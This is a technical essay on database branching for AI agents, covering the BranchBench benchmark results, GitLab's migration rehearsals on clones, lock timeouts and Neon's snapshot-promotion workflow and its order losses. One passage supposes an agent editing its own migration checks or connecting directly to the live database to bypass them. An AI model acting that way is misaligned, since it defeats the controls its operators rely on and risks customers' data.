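Replit gives each app one development database. That suits one agent doing one thing at a time, but an agent that compares several solutions needs a copy for each. Liu and colleagues report that agents on Neon created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks. They don't explain how they counted, so the figures could describe a typical agent or all agents together. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents created 97% of new Neon branches in October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. Databricks wants to sell databases for agents, but as Neon's owner it is also in the best position to count these branches.

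Liu and colleagues argue that agents know less about a particular database than its staff do, and compensate by trying far more solutions. Ang and colleagues cite an experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, in which the success rate rose from 3.4% to 30.6% when the agent explored a tree of alternatives. For tasks like these, a copy may have to include files and running programs as well as a database.

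Most agents don't work this way yet. On one platform that Neon describes, users can run up to four agents at once, each on a branch that takes about 200 milliseconds to create.

### Three ways to share unchanged data

Gou and colleagues copied a 100 GB table by writing every row again, which took about 115 seconds and 34 GB of disk space. A copy-on-write clone of the same table took 0.2 seconds and about 300 kilobytes. Copy-on-write systems differ in which pieces of data they share between copies, and this affects which operations are slow afterwards.

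In TigerData and Xata, two hosted versions of PostgreSQL, branches share disk blocks. The storage system underneath the database divides the disk into blocks of 4 to 64 KB and copies a block only when its contents change. This requires no changes to PostgreSQL. But each branch needs its own running copy of PostgreSQL, which takes time to start, and a small edit can cause the system to copy much more data than was changed. If the shop's agent corrects the price of one kettle, the system may copy a block that also holds several hundred other products.

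PostgreSQL 18 can make similar clones on a single machine if the file system supports them, but nobody else can be connected to the original database while it is being cloned. The example shop would have to disconnect its customers every time an agent needed a branch.

PostgreSQL records every change in a write-ahead log before changing the data itself, so that it can recover after a crash. Neon sends this log to separate storage servers, which can use it to rebuild a page (one of the fixed-size pieces in which PostgreSQL stores tables) as it was at an earlier moment. To create a branch, Neon marks a point in the log, and the branch adds its own changes from there. Neon's *Branching* states that this puts no extra load on the original, which matters if the original is a live database.

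The work comes later, when a branch first reads a page and the storage servers may have to replay a chain of log records to build it. Neon also has to keep old records for as long as any branch depends on them, so a forgotten branch can use up storage, much as a forgotten transaction does. Each branch also gets its own server, which must start before the agent can connect.

Dolt, a database made by DoltHub, stores each table as a tree with the rows in its leaves. It identifies every piece of the tree by a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Pieces with the same contents have the same hash, so Dolt needs to store them only once. A branch is a pointer to the top of a tree, so creating or switching branches is very fast. When an agent changes a price, Dolt writes a new leaf and new versions of the few pieces above it, and reuses the rest. Comparing two branches is also fast because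 Dolt can skip the parts with matching hashes. The drawbacks are that Dolt has to work down through the tree to read a row and that all the branches share one server.

### The benchmark

In April 2026, Ang and colleagues at Columbia University published BranchBench to measure the overhead of giving agents many copies of a database. In the benchmark, workers repeat a loop called branch-mutate-evaluate. Each time, a worker creates a branch from an existing one, changes the schema or the rows, and runs queries to evaluate the result. Depending on the workload, it may then delete the branch. The workers run prepared SQL commands and don't use a language model.

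There are five workloads:

- **Software development:** agents add features to an app, change the database to fit and run tests.
- **Failure reproduction:** an agent searches for the transaction that caused an error. With 1,000 suspects, it replays the first 500 on a branch and checks for the error, then keeps halving the range, so about ten branches are enough.
- **Data cleaning:** agents try several repairs for each fault in the data and compare the results.
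- **Tree search:** agents explore long sequences of decisions, such as which warehouse should ship each order, and keep returning to the most promising ones. The full name is Monte Carlo tree search.
- **Simulation:** 1,000 workers each play out a random series of orders on a separate branch, to estimate how often the company would run out of stock.

Ang and colleagues tested six systems, limiting each workload to two hours. They used Neon, Xata and TigerData as hosted services and ran the other three on a rented Amazon server with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Those three were Doltgres, a version of Dolt that accepts PostgreSQL commands, and two plain PostgreSQL methods, savepoints and the clone feature.

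### Neither fast branches nor fast queries were enough

No system completed all five workloads. Neon and Dolt came closest to being usable for the whole range, and these are their results:

| Workload | Workers × steps each | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 5 × 20 | 25 of 100 steps | completed |
| Failure reproduction | 1 × 10 | completed | completed |
| Data cleaning | 10 × 20 | 26 of 200 steps | completed |
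| Tree search | 10 × 100 | 33 of 1,000 steps | 170 of 1,000 steps |
| Simulation | 1,000 × 1 | 348 of 1,000 steps | did not finish |

Both plain PostgreSQL methods could run failure reproduction and simulation, which delete each branch right after checking it, but not the other three. TigerData completed only failure reproduction. Xata completed none of the five, and the company disabled the researchers' access during the tests.

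Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and up to 1,500 times slower at switching between them. It also allowed only 20 branches to run at once, because each one has its own server. The benchmark counts a refused branch as a failed step and moves on, so Neon's 3% completion rate in the tree search mostly reflects this cap. Neon documents the cap as a soft limit, according to DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a summary by the same research group, but Ang and colleagues hit it even on Neon's highest subscription tier.

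Dolt created branches with little overhead, but it was 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon at joins, which combine several tables, and at queries that read a range of rows. It ran out of time after 17% of the tree search. Dolt was faster at looking up a single row, because its queries didn't have to cross a network to a hosted service. When many branches read at once, Neon's total capacity grew almost in line with the number of branches, up to the cap, while Dolt's stopped growing at four branches.

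### Why Dolt's reads were slow

Ang and colleagues attribute the slow reads to Dolt's tree, which they say takes longer to search as branches and changes accumulate. But in one of their own tests, adding branches did not slow reads when only one branch was active, which counts against this explanation.

DoltHub (2026) accepted that its storage has higher overhead than PostgreSQL's, but saw "no good excuse" for a query taking 4,000 times as long. Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) traced two of the slow queries to how Doltgres planned them. One of them fetches about 100 neighboring orders. It took 1,032 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 in PostgreSQL, because Doltgres read all 150,000 orders instead of using the primary key to find the right ones. After a fix, it took 1.58 milliseconds.

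The other query evaluates the simulation. It took 44 seconds in Doltgres and 0.2 in PostgreSQL, mainly because Doltgres chose a slow method of joining two tables. Several improvements cut the Doltgres time to 4 seconds, still about 18 times slower than PostgreSQL.

DoltHub sells Dolt, so it has an interest in blaming a bug rather than the design, but its explanation is specific and the fix for the range query clearly worked. At least part of the gap therefore came from the immaturity of one product and is not inherent to every system with lightweight branches. But the explanation is incomplete, because DoltHub's test of the simulation query began with a gap of about 206, not 4,000. The load from many branches may also have contributed.

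Later results also suggest the trade-off isn't permanent. Gou and colleagues' database finished a 1,000-agent simulation in 400 seconds, while Dolt failed to finish it within two hours. That test used far more data, but also a much larger server. Sheng and colleagues report that Bauplan has run jobs on hundreds of thousands of branches. However, Bauplan stores data for analysis, which programs usually write in large batches, and it doesn't have to handle a shop's constant small updates.

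### What copies cost in storage and money

A new branch takes up almost no space, but it can grow quickly. In the software development workload, Neon's branches used 4.0 GB of extra storage and Dolt's used 93 MB. The agents add a column and fill it in for every customer, which changes many pages that a Neon branch would otherwise share with its parent. Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps, so the difference per step may be even larger.

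Dolt used more space than Neon in data cleaning, 94 MB compared with 5 MB. When an agent adds a column with a default value, Dolt writes that value into every row, while PostgreSQL records it once. Dolt also used 64 MB in failure reproduction, where Neon reported zero, because Dolt keeps the history of deleted branches. These comparisons are rough because Neon's storage figures start 15 minutes into a run and then update only once an hour, so they can miss branches that agents create and delete in between.

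The prices are low for moderate use. Neon's plans include 10 or 25 branches per project, according to its November 2026 price list, and each extra branch costs $1.50 a month. Paid projects can have up to 5,000. Neon bills a child branch's storage only for what has changed, and an idle branch's server can shut down and then costs nothing. If an agent uses 1,000 branches over a month, each running for one hour on a server with about 1 GB of memory, the more expensive paid plan charges about $56 for the servers and at most $2 for the branches.

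Databricks bills a branch without an expiry date for its full size, even if the branch still shares all its data with the live database. Storing a 100 GB live database with one such branch costs as much as storing 200 GB. A team can avoid this by setting an expiry date, which also removes unneeded branches that agents haven't deleted.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Comparing Neon's hosted service with Dolt on a rented server is unfair to both. Neon's times include delays from the network and the company's control system, while Dolt had to run everything on one server. Ang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They tried to run Neon's open-source version themselves but could not get it to work reliably. They argue that the main bottlenecks would remain, which is plausible for the cap on running branches and for the slow joins, but the exact ratios are less reliable.

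A large ratio can also mean a short delay. If Dolt switches branches in one millisecond, a system that is 1,500 times slower takes 1.5 seconds. A real agent's model may run for a minute between steps. Each worker in the tree search has 100 steps, so the model would run for 100 minutes in total, and switching branches once per step would add 2.5 minutes. A 44-second query in every step would add 73 minutes. For agents this slow, Neon's slow switching matters much less than Dolt's slow joins or a cap that prevents the agent from getting a branch at all.

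A more serious omission is activity by other users or agents. Ang and colleagues deliberately assume that there is none and that every branch comes from a single starting state. In the shop example, no customer places an order and no manager corrects a price while the agent works. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a thousand branches would slow down the live shop.

BranchBench measures the cost of isolation but does not test reconciliation, because it never merges a branch's changes back into the original. The interface that Ang and colleagues use to test every database has operations for creating, connecting to and deleting a branch, and for running SQL on it, but none for merging. A database could therefore complete all five workloads without being able to bring even one corrected price back to the live data.

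BranchBench is inconsistent about which systems can merge branches. Its feature table has ticks for Dolt, TigerData and Xata, but according to the text, only Dolt has built-in merging and comparison. The text is more plausible, because TigerData and Xata share disk blocks without tracking the rows inside them, so their branching gives them no way to match one product's price across two branches. The ticks may refer to something weaker, such as restoring one Neon branch from another, which the platform with four parallel agents calls a "merge". DoltHub disputes a different entry in the table, which lists Dolt as unable to run one query across several branches.

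### When there aren't enough copies

A team that can't get a copy quickly can put several agents on one shared test database or let them use the live one. Shared staging databases are common enough that Databricks advertises branches as a replacement for them.

A shared test database protects the live data, but agents can still disrupt each other's work. Suppose one agent at the shop renames the price column while another is testing a discount. The second agent's test fails, and that agent may start to "repair" correct code. If both agents change prices, a diff shows their changes together, and the reviewer has to work out who changed which rows before discarding one agent's work. Resetting the database would destroy both agents' work, so the team will tend to put it off, and the test data will look less and less like the shop's real data.

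Giving agents access to the live data is worse, but people may stop keeping systems separate for even a small saving, as Grigorev did when he combined his two sites.

In the earlier example, 50 of the shop's 1,000 tasks led to a damaging change, and 8 of those changes harmed the live database even with a copy for every task. Suppose the shop has copies for only 600 tasks and runs the other 400 on live data. If the mistakes are spread evenly, those 400 tasks make 20 damaging changes to the live database, and about 5 more reach it from the copies. The total rises from 8 to about 25, although the agent and the reviewers are as good as before.

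A company with a handful of agents can avoid this problem today. DAPLab acknowledges that current production workloads don't fully stress these databases, and four branches at 200 milliseconds each take less than a second in total. The problem affects teams whose agents search through hundreds of alternatives. Those teams can delete weak candidates sooner or, if the agent can try its options one after another, use savepoints on a single branch.

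## GitLab: rehearsing a change to table structure before running it live

GitLab runs GitLab.com, a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. In 2021 it designed a test that runs new migrations on a full-size clone of its live database before anyone can merge them. Programmers can see how a change behaves on real rows, whereas Replit's agent develops its schema changes on a few test rows. GitLab built the test for people, but it works just as well on a migration that an agent wrote.

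### From proposal to test report

abrandl (2021), in *Database Testing*, explains that migrations often passed every check and then failed on the live database. The automatic tests used a very small database, and even the staging database was less than 5% of the live one's size.

GitLab keeps a replica that follows the live database but serves no users. Database Lab, a tool from Postgres.ai, makes a writable copy-on-write clone of the replica within seconds. GitLab considered removing sensitive data from the clones but decided against it, partly because doing so would change how fast queries run.

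The test now works as follows, according to GitLab's *Database migration pipeline* and the original design:

1. A programmer proposes a change in a merge request and starts the test by hand once the change is ready for review.
2. The test system creates a clone, fetches the proposed code and runs its migrations on the clone.
3. It records how long each migration took, whether it succeeded and how much the database grew. It also lists every query, with its timing and the number of rows it changed.
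4. Some migrations work through a large table in the background, in small batches. The system runs a sample of these batches, taken from across the whole table, for 30 minutes.
5. A bot posts the results in the merge request, with warnings about errors and slow queries.
6. The clone expires. Until then, database maintainers can examine it.

Nobody can merge the change until the test succeeds. Reviewers can compare the measured times with the limits in GitLab's *Migration Style Guide* and GitLab's *Query performance guidelines*:

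| What the test times | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
| Migration that runs before new code goes live | 3 minutes |
| Migration that runs separately, after the release | 10 minutes |
| Ordinary query within a migration | 100 milliseconds |
| Building an index without blocking writes | 5 minutes before a release, 20 minutes after |
| Query in a background migration | 1 second |

These are guidelines, so a person may still have to judge a migration that is slow but succeeds. GitLab also warns that the clone "can underestimate" how long a change takes on GitLab.com, and has set the 20-minute limit low for this reason.

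### A queue that forms only on the live database

*Database Lab Engine 2.4*, a 2021 release announcement, said that clones "will behave identically to production" because they have the same data and generate the same query plans. That is roughly right for a query running alone. But no customers use the clone, so a migration there never has to compete with their queries.

The difference matters because of locks. A query that only reads a table takes a weak lock, which many queries can hold at once. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, this lock conflicts only with an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock. Adding a column requires an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock.

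Suppose the example shop's orders table receives 200 queries a second. An employee's sales report is reading the table and has 30 seconds left when the agent's migration tries to add a gift-message column. The migration has to wait for the report to finish, and every later query on the table waits behind the migration, even though those queries could have run alongside the report. After 30 seconds, 200 × 30 = 6,000 queries are waiting. The migration then gets its lock and finishes in a few milliseconds.

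The shop doesn't recover immediately. If its database can handle 500 queries a second and 200 new ones arrive each second, it needs another 20 seconds to clear the backlog. Pages that have nothing to do with orders can stop loading too, because programs usually share a limited number of database connections. If the shop has 100, waiting queries use them all up within half a second.

Nobody is running a sales report on the clone, so the same script gets its lock immediately and finishes in milliseconds, however often the agent repeats the test.

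A clone can still reveal that a migration holds a lock for too long. On January 29, 2026, a migration locked the live database of the Open Build Service, which builds software packages, and disrupted the service for about 1 hour and 45 minutes. Open Build Service's *Post-mortem* (2026) attributes the disruption to the migration's long run time, which a rehearsal on a full-size copy would probably have shown. abrandl's design had a report of dangerous locks, but GitLab's current list of results doesn't include one.

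### Short waits and repeated attempts

The usual remedy is to make the migration give up quickly and try again later. Samokhvalov (2021), in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, an article on Postgres.ai's own site, recommends combining retries with PostgreSQL's `lock_timeout` setting:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '100ms';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN gift_message text;
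COMMIT;
```

If the sales report is still running after 100 milliseconds, the migration fails and the roughly 20 queries behind it can proceed. GitLab's migration tools time out and retry automatically, making up to 50 attempts over 40 minutes. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting the lock, all 50 would fail about 0.5% of the time. But on a table where some long transaction is always open, each attempt's chance may be close to zero.

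After the 50th failure, GitLab's standard method tries once more without a lock timeout. A separate limit on every statement ends that attempt's wait after 15 seconds. At the shop's rate of traffic, the attempt could hold up 3,000 queries.

The Build's *All your GUCs in a row* points out that `lock_timeout` limits only the wait for a lock. A column type change that rewrites the whole table might get its lock in under a millisecond and then hold it for an hour. The rehearsal should catch this, because the script would also run for a long time on the clone. The timeout also applies to each lock separately, so a transaction with five changes can wait almost five times as long as intended. While it waits for the next lock, it keeps the ones it already has. An agent should therefore put changes to different busy tables into separate migrations.

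### Four attempts to remove one foreign key

In the summer of 2026, GitLab had trouble with a migration that took only seconds on the clone. GitLab was enlarging the ID columns in its deployments table because the old column type cannot hold numbers above 2,147,483,647. The conversion left behind eight temporary indexes and a temporary foreign key that linked the table to projects. *Drop tmp bigint indexes and FK for deployments phase two* was the merge request to remove them. A developer's own database lacked the temporary columns, so the script did nothing there, and the merge request called the test on a clone "the meaningful check".

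On the live database, the script removed the indexes but not the foreign key. This was worse than removing neither, because whenever somebody deleted a project, PostgreSQL had to look for matching deployments, and without an index it had to read the entire table. A bug report, *Projects scheduled for deletion cannot be deleted immediately*, describes attempts on August 7 to permanently delete an empty GitLab project, which timed out even though the website indicated that they had succeeded.

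The next script only removed the foreign key and took about 4 to 6 seconds on the clone. On the live database, PostgreSQL was running an urgent clean-up of the deployments table, so the script stopped early, as its programmers intended. GitLab's system recorded this as a successful run and would never have run the script again. A third script ran out of retries before it could get exclusive locks on both the projects and deployments tables.

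GitLab's *Retry dropping tmp bigint FK for deployments with longer locks* was the fourth attempt to drop the foreign key. The earlier script had waited at most 2 seconds for a lock on each try. The new one waited 1, 2, 3, 5 and then 7 seconds, with a minute's pause between tries, and could run this series up to three times. In the worst case, it would spend 54 seconds waiting for locks. A longer timeout makes success more likely, but each failure also delays more customers. At 200 queries a second, a 7-second wait holds up 1,400 queries.

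The longer waits apparently worked, since GitLab later completed the conversion. GitLab's *Reorder deployments bigint cleanup so the FK sorts first* then corrected the order of the scripts for other installations. GitLab's documentation already required programmers to remove a foreign key before its supporting indexes. If the first script had followed that rule and stopped when it couldn't remove the key, people could have kept deleting projects. The clone test didn't reveal the ordering problem, because both removals succeed there and either order produces the same schema.

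When retries keep failing, GitLab staff run the migration by hand at a quiet time, usually early Monday morning in the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Running Post-deployment Migrations Manually through a Change Request*.

### Indexes and the queries that need them

An ordinary `CREATE INDEX` blocks writes to the table until it finishes. On a large table this could stop the shop from taking orders for several minutes. PostgreSQL's `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY` lets writes continue, but it has to run outside a transaction, so a later failure in the migration won't undo it.

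Building an index also takes processing power and disk capacity. On January 26, 2026, the software company Harness built one on a live table with more than 70 million records, and one of its services failed intermittently for about 13 minutes. Harness' *Policy evaluation(OPA) failure in Prod2* (2026) attributes the failures to the extra load and doesn't mention locks. The same build wouldn't have slowed anyone down on an otherwise idle clone.

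Removing an index can be more dangerous, and it looks harmless in a rehearsal because no queries on the clone depend on the index. In January 2026 a GitLab migration removed an index that live queries still needed. GitLab's *2026-01-06* (2026) reports that the slow queries overwhelmed the main database and left a backlog of 600,000 to 700,000 jobs, until staff recreated the index. The style guide has a query that checks how often live traffic has used an index over the past 30 days. An agent can run it with read-only access to the monitoring data.

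A more ambitious solution is to run realistic traffic on the copy. *Database Traffic Replay* (mattkasa, stomlinson and zbraddock, 2025) proposes recording up to an hour of GitLab.com's queries and replaying them, at normal speed or faster, on a copy restored to the moment when the recording began. The proposal is mainly for testing capacity and server settings, but a migration run during the replay would encounter realistic locks. Engineers still couldn't predict from the replay whether someone would be running a long report during the live migration.

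### Keeping the old and new structures side by side

A migration can run without errors and still break programs that use the old schema. If the shop renames its "phone" column to "mobile", the command finishes almost instantly, but any running copy of the shop's program that queries "phone" gets an error. Updating the program first doesn't help, because the new version would query a column that doesn't exist yet.

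The solution is to expand the schema before contracting it:

1. Add an empty "mobile" column and leave "phone" in place.
2. Release a version of the program that writes every new number to both columns.
3. Copy the existing numbers across in small batches.
4. Release a version that reads and writes only "mobile".
5. Delete "phone" once no running program uses it.

Each version of the program works with the schema in place when it runs, and no step needs a long lock. The shop can also return to the previous version at most stages. But after step 4 the program no longer writes new numbers to "phone", so the shop would have to copy them into that column before going back.

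GitLab's ID conversions follow this pattern over several releases. For one related table, GitLab's *Migrate Deployments and related Tables to BigInt* records that the new columns took over on September 15, 2026, in version 19.5. GitLab scheduled the old columns for removal in 19.6 and planned to remove the rules that tell its program to ignore them in 19.7. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* explains that GitLab must not ignore and delete a column in the same release, because running copies of the program may still look for that column.

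An agent could write all these steps in an afternoon, but the shop would have to spread them over several releases, so somebody has to keep track of unfinished changes after the agent's session ends. Even GitLab fell behind on one change. An ignore rule was due to be removed in November 2025, but the old columns were still in the live database in September 2026.

### Rules that software can enforce on an agent

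The rule to set a lock timeout is the easiest to enforce. Bytebase's *Postgres Schema Migration without Downtime Best Practice* recommends setting one on the database account that runs migrations, so it applies even if the agent omits it. A script can still override the setting, so a second check is useful. pgfence's *The lock_timeout Death Spiral* describes a tool that prevents a migration from merging if it sets no timeout. The tool also detects a timeout of zero, which means waiting forever. For retries, the agent can use a tool such as pgroll, which repeats failed attempts automatically, according to Xata's *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue*.

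A company can also require a successful rehearsal, as GitLab does, and reject scripts that build an index on an existing table in the ordinary, blocking way. GitLab uses RuboCop, a program that checks code against fixed rules, to find common mistakes in migrations. These checks apply equally to scripts written by agents and by people, but they offer little protection if the agent can edit the rules or connect directly to the live database.

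Software can only partly enforce expand-then-contract. It can reject a script that renames a column, or require a certain number of releases between ignoring a column and deleting it. But it can't reliably detect from the script whether a forgotten reporting program still reads "phone". To find out, the shop would need to look at live queries, and a report that runs once a year might not appear among them.

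### When the live schema changes after the rehearsal

A rehearsal also becomes less reliable with time, because the live schema may change before the script runs, which is called drift. Suppose two indexes on the shop's orders table serve the same queries. On Monday an agent rehearses removing one, and the queries remain fast because the other is still there. On Tuesday an employee notices the duplicate and removes the other index. The agent's script runs on Wednesday without an error, and the table now has neither index.

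GitLab's process allows some drift because the migrations that follow a release run about once a day, when the release manager decides. Its test report therefore lists migrations that programmers have merged but GitLab.com has not yet run.

The live schema may also differ from the one described in the code. One index involved in the deployments conversion had no temporary counterpart on GitLab.com, so the programmers made the clean-up script tolerate missing indexes. In GitLab's *Self-hosted docker upgrade from 18.10 to 18.11 fails*, a 2026 upgrade of a self-hosted installation stopped because a migration required an index that did not exist. A clone of GitLab.com can't reveal such differences in a customer's database.

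The script can also change after the rehearsal. GitLab's *Database Group Triage for week ending 2025-09-26* (2025) lists a bug in which database testing missed a faulty migration because the code changed after verification. GitLab now attaches the test result to a specific version of the code, so a reviewer can see which version passed.

A team can prevent drift by freezing the schema between rehearsal and execution. GitLab's *Database upgrade DDL lock* describes a similar freeze during major PostgreSQL upgrades, when programmers can't merge schema changes but other releases continue. The shop could instead save a description of the clone's schema and compare it with the live one just before running the script. If they differ, the agent can make a new clone and rehearse again. In the example of the two indexes, this comparison would have stopped the script on Wednesday morning.

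## Neon: replacing the live database with the agent's copy

GitLab runs each migration twice, first on a clone and then on the live database. Neon has published a workflow that skips the second run and instead makes a copy of the tested database the live one. The team knows that the version going live is the one it tested, including new rows such as shipping rates, and no migration has to wait for a sales report to finish. But customers' recent writes disappear from the live database.

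### From development copy to live database

Longoria (2025), in *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production*, describes the workflow for platforms where AI agents build apps and for systems that manage the content of websites. She writes that many Neon customers already use it. It has four regular steps:

1. The team takes a snapshot of the live database and restores it as a separate branch called "dev". Both are now root branches, which have no parent.
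2. The agent works on short-lived children of dev, perhaps one for each feature. The team applies the successful changes to dev with migration files or scripts.
3. To promote dev, the team takes a snapshot of the live database in case it needs to go back. It then takes a snapshot of dev and restores that one over the live database.
4. Afterwards, the team restores a fresh snapshot of the live database over dev, so the next version starts from current data.

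Dev has to be a root branch because Neon can only take snapshots of root branches. Neon doesn't merge a child branch into dev either, so the team still has to repeat the agent's work once, in step 2.

The restore in step 3 is fast because it doesn't copy the data. Neon's *Database versioning with snapshots* explains that Neon creates a new branch from the snapshot, then moves the live database's server and address to it. The new branch takes the live branch's name, and Neon adds "(old)" to the name of the original. The address stays the same, so the shop's program keeps using the same connection string. Longoria says the interruption lasts milliseconds, or occasionally up to a second, and recommends that programs retry their queries automatically. A program that connects before the switch has finished may still reach the old database.

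### Aiming the restore at the right branch

According to Neon's *Backup & restore*, a restored branch keeps its name and address but gets a new ID. Longoria writes that dev keeps its ID when the team refreshes it, but this seems to be a mistake. A script that stored the old ID could keep taking nightly snapshots of the "(old)" branch, which no longer receives orders. A restore command that doesn't name a target can also replace an "(old)" branch instead of the live one.

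Until November 2026, an agent could make a worse mistake using Neon's own MCP server. If it restored a snapshot without naming a target, the tool overwrote the branch that the snapshot came from. An agent trying only to look at last week's live data could therefore have replaced the current data with it. Neon's *Changelog* reports that the tool now creates a separate branch by default, which the agent can check before switching to it.

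### Neon's case against merging

Longoria argues that databases, unlike code, don't merge cleanly. Her stronger reason is that merging diverged databases is "not safe or well-defined in Postgres". Her other reason, that code merges cleanly because it is text, is weak because two edits to a program can merge without a conflict and still break it.

Two examples show in what sense the merge is not well-defined. Suppose the shop has 10 kettles in stock when the team makes the copy. Two hours later, the stock count is 8 on the copy and 9 on the live database, where a customer has bought one. If the agent removed two damaged kettles from the count, the correct number is 7. If it entered the result of a warehouse count made after the sale, the correct number is 8. The stored numbers are 10, 8 and 9 in both cases, so a program that compares only the data can't always choose correctly.

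Merging can also be unsafe when the two sides changed different rows. Suppose the shop's van can carry 20 orders on Friday and already has 15. The agent moves 3 more orders to Friday on the copy, while 4 customers choose Friday delivery on the live site. Each database stays within the limit, with 18 and 19 orders, but a merge would put 22 orders on the van. No row changed on both sides, so comparing rows reveals no conflict. If the limit exists only in the shop's program, the database won't reject the result either.

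Neon's *Move changes from a branch to production* notes that PostgreSQL has no built-in way to reconcile a row that changed on both branches.

This is a good argument against merging databases without review, but a much weaker one for replacement, because replacement also involves picking between the two versions and always keeps the copy. Replacement would set the kettle count to 8, which may be wrong. It would also delete every new order from the live database, although the agent's work doesn't conflict with most of them. Git4Data and Dolt instead merge the two databases row by row.

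### What happens to a morning's orders

Suppose the shop takes two orders a minute, and the last one before 10:00 is number 5,000. The team refreshes dev at 10:00, and the agent works until shortly before noon.

| Time | What the team does | Orders since 10:00 in the live database |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Copies the live database to dev | 0 |
| 11:55 | Takes the rollback snapshot of the live database | 230 |
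| 12:00, before the restore | Prepares to promote dev | 240 |
| 12:00, after the restore | Reopens the shop on the agent's version | 0 |

All 240 orders are still in the "(old)" branch that Neon creates automatically. The rollback snapshot contains the first 230, so the last 10 exist only in the "(old)" branch. The customers have paid and received confirmation e-mails, but the warehouse staff can't see their orders.

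The restore also reverses changes to existing rows. An order a customer cancelled at 11:00 is active again, and the prices the manager corrected by hand are wrong again unless the agent also fixed them. Neon's *Instant restore*, which covers the closely related restore to an earlier moment, warns that such a restore overwrites all databases on the branch. This includes the accounts in Neon's sign-in service, so a customer who registered at 11:00 would have no account at noon. Files in Neon's object storage don't return to their earlier state, so a photo a customer uploaded for a personalized mug would remain after its order was gone.

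Replacing the live database also sets the order-number counter back to its value on dev. If the agent added no orders there, the first customer to order after noon gets number 5,001, which is already in another customer's confirmation e-mail.

### A warning with the wrong starting time

Longoria does warn that any live data created or changed after the production snapshot will be missing, and specifies that she means the snapshot taken at the start of promotion. Neon's technical guide to the same process, *Implementing a snapshot-based promotion workflow*, repeats this warning. In the example, that snapshot is taken at 11:55, so the warning covers only 10 of the 240 orders the shop loses.

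The restore takes its data from dev, not from the rollback snapshot, and dev last received live data at 10:00. If the team had last refreshed dev a week earlier, the shop would lose about 20,000 orders, however recent the rollback snapshot was.

Because of this mistake, a careful team might close the shop at 11:55, take both snapshots, restore dev and reopen at noon, believing that no order could be lost. The 230 orders from before 11:55 would still be missing. Refreshing dev at 11:55 wouldn't solve this, because it would replace everything on dev, including the agent's work.

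Longoria also overstates the range of uses the workflow can handle. One of her two use cases is a website that keeps receiving form submissions while an editor prepares a new version. Its requirements include losing no live writes. Restoring dev over the live database can't meet this requirement unless the customer's own software saves or replaces the writes missing from dev.

### Rolling back loses the afternoon

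Suppose the team discovers at 13:30 that the new version charges the wrong sales tax. The shop has taken 180 more orders since noon. Rolling back to the 11:55 snapshot takes a moment and restores 230 of the morning's orders, but it removes all 180 new ones.

The shop has now taken 420 orders since 10:00, but the live database contains only 230 of them. Another 10 are in the first "(old)" branch, and 180 are in a second one, which Neon created during the rollback. Rolling back to the first "(old)" branch instead of the snapshot would have recovered all 240 morning orders, but not the 180 from the afternoon.

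A rollback is therefore safest in the first few minutes, when few customers have written to the new version. After several busy hours, it may be better to keep the new version and correct the tax with a small change to the live database.

After a promotion, the team may also be unable to undo just the last few minutes of changes. The live database is then a branch made from a snapshot, and according to Neon's current documentation, such branches don't support point-in-time restore. The limit may be temporary, because the error message mentions a restore that is "still ongoing", but Neon doesn't say how long it would last. Taking another snapshot soon after promotion would at least give the team a recent state to return to. Each snapshot of a 100 GB database costs $9 a month at Neon's current price.

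### When replacement is sound

Replacement loses no customer data if nobody writes to the live database. In Longoria's other use case, editors make all their changes in previews and then publish one preview, while visitors can only read the live site. The team can also replace a database whose new rows it doesn't need, such as a demo database with invented customers.

The example shop could make part of its data read-only in this way. It could store its product descriptions in one Neon project, where an agent prepares new versions, and its orders in another. Replacing the descriptions then wouldn't affect the orders. Separate databases on the same branch wouldn't be enough, because restoring a branch affects all its databases. But a PostgreSQL foreign key can't connect two databases, so the shop would have to check for itself that every order refers to an existing product.

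If customers do write to the live database, the shop can pause those writes. The pause has to start before the team makes the last copy of the live data and last until the copy is live. Prisma's *Migrate from Neon* gives the same order for a move to another host, with writes stopped before the final copy and resumed only after the new database has passed its checks and traffic has switched to it.

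For the shop, this would mean closing from 10:00 to noon while the agent works. The team can shorten the closure by letting the agent work on an earlier copy and saving its commands as a script. The team then closes the shop, refreshes dev, runs the script and checks the result before promoting dev. If this takes 15 minutes, the shop turns away about 30 orders but loses none that it has accepted. This amounts to re-running the agent's work, but doing so on dev lets the team inspect the result before customers use it.

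Another solution is to keep the copy up to date while the team works on it. Neon describes how Amazon's database service does this with a blue/green deployment, which continually sends changes from the live "blue" database to the "green" copy until the switch. The copy would then include the 240 orders too. This suits changes that leave most of the data alone, but an agent's edits can interfere with the updates. One method Amazon uses is logical replication, which sends changes to individual rows. In PostgreSQL, logical replication stops if an incoming row breaks a constraint, and a person has to resolve the conflict. If the agent has deleted a product from the copy, PostgreSQL skips a later update to that product.

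### Putting the missing orders back

Users who can't stop writes have to reconcile the two databases themselves. Longoria mentions this "application-level backfilling or reconciliation" only briefly, but it may be most of the work for a shop.

Backfilling means copying the missing rows into the new live database. Neon suggests an extension called `postgres_fdw`, which lets one PostgreSQL database query another. The shop could use it to read the 240 orders from the "(old)" branch and insert them. But if the shop starts at 12:30, 60 new customers already have order numbers 5,001 to 5,060. Neon's sample command updates the existing row when two IDs match, so on the orders table it would replace details of new orders with those of old ones. Telling PostgreSQL to skip matching IDs would leave out 60 of the morning's orders.

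The team can prevent this by raising the counter on dev to 10,000 before the promotion. Orders placed after noon would then start at 10,001, and the morning's orders could keep their original numbers. Netlify, a web hosting company, recommends long random IDs called UUIDs for tables that receive new rows on several branches, because two branches are extremely unlikely to generate the same one.

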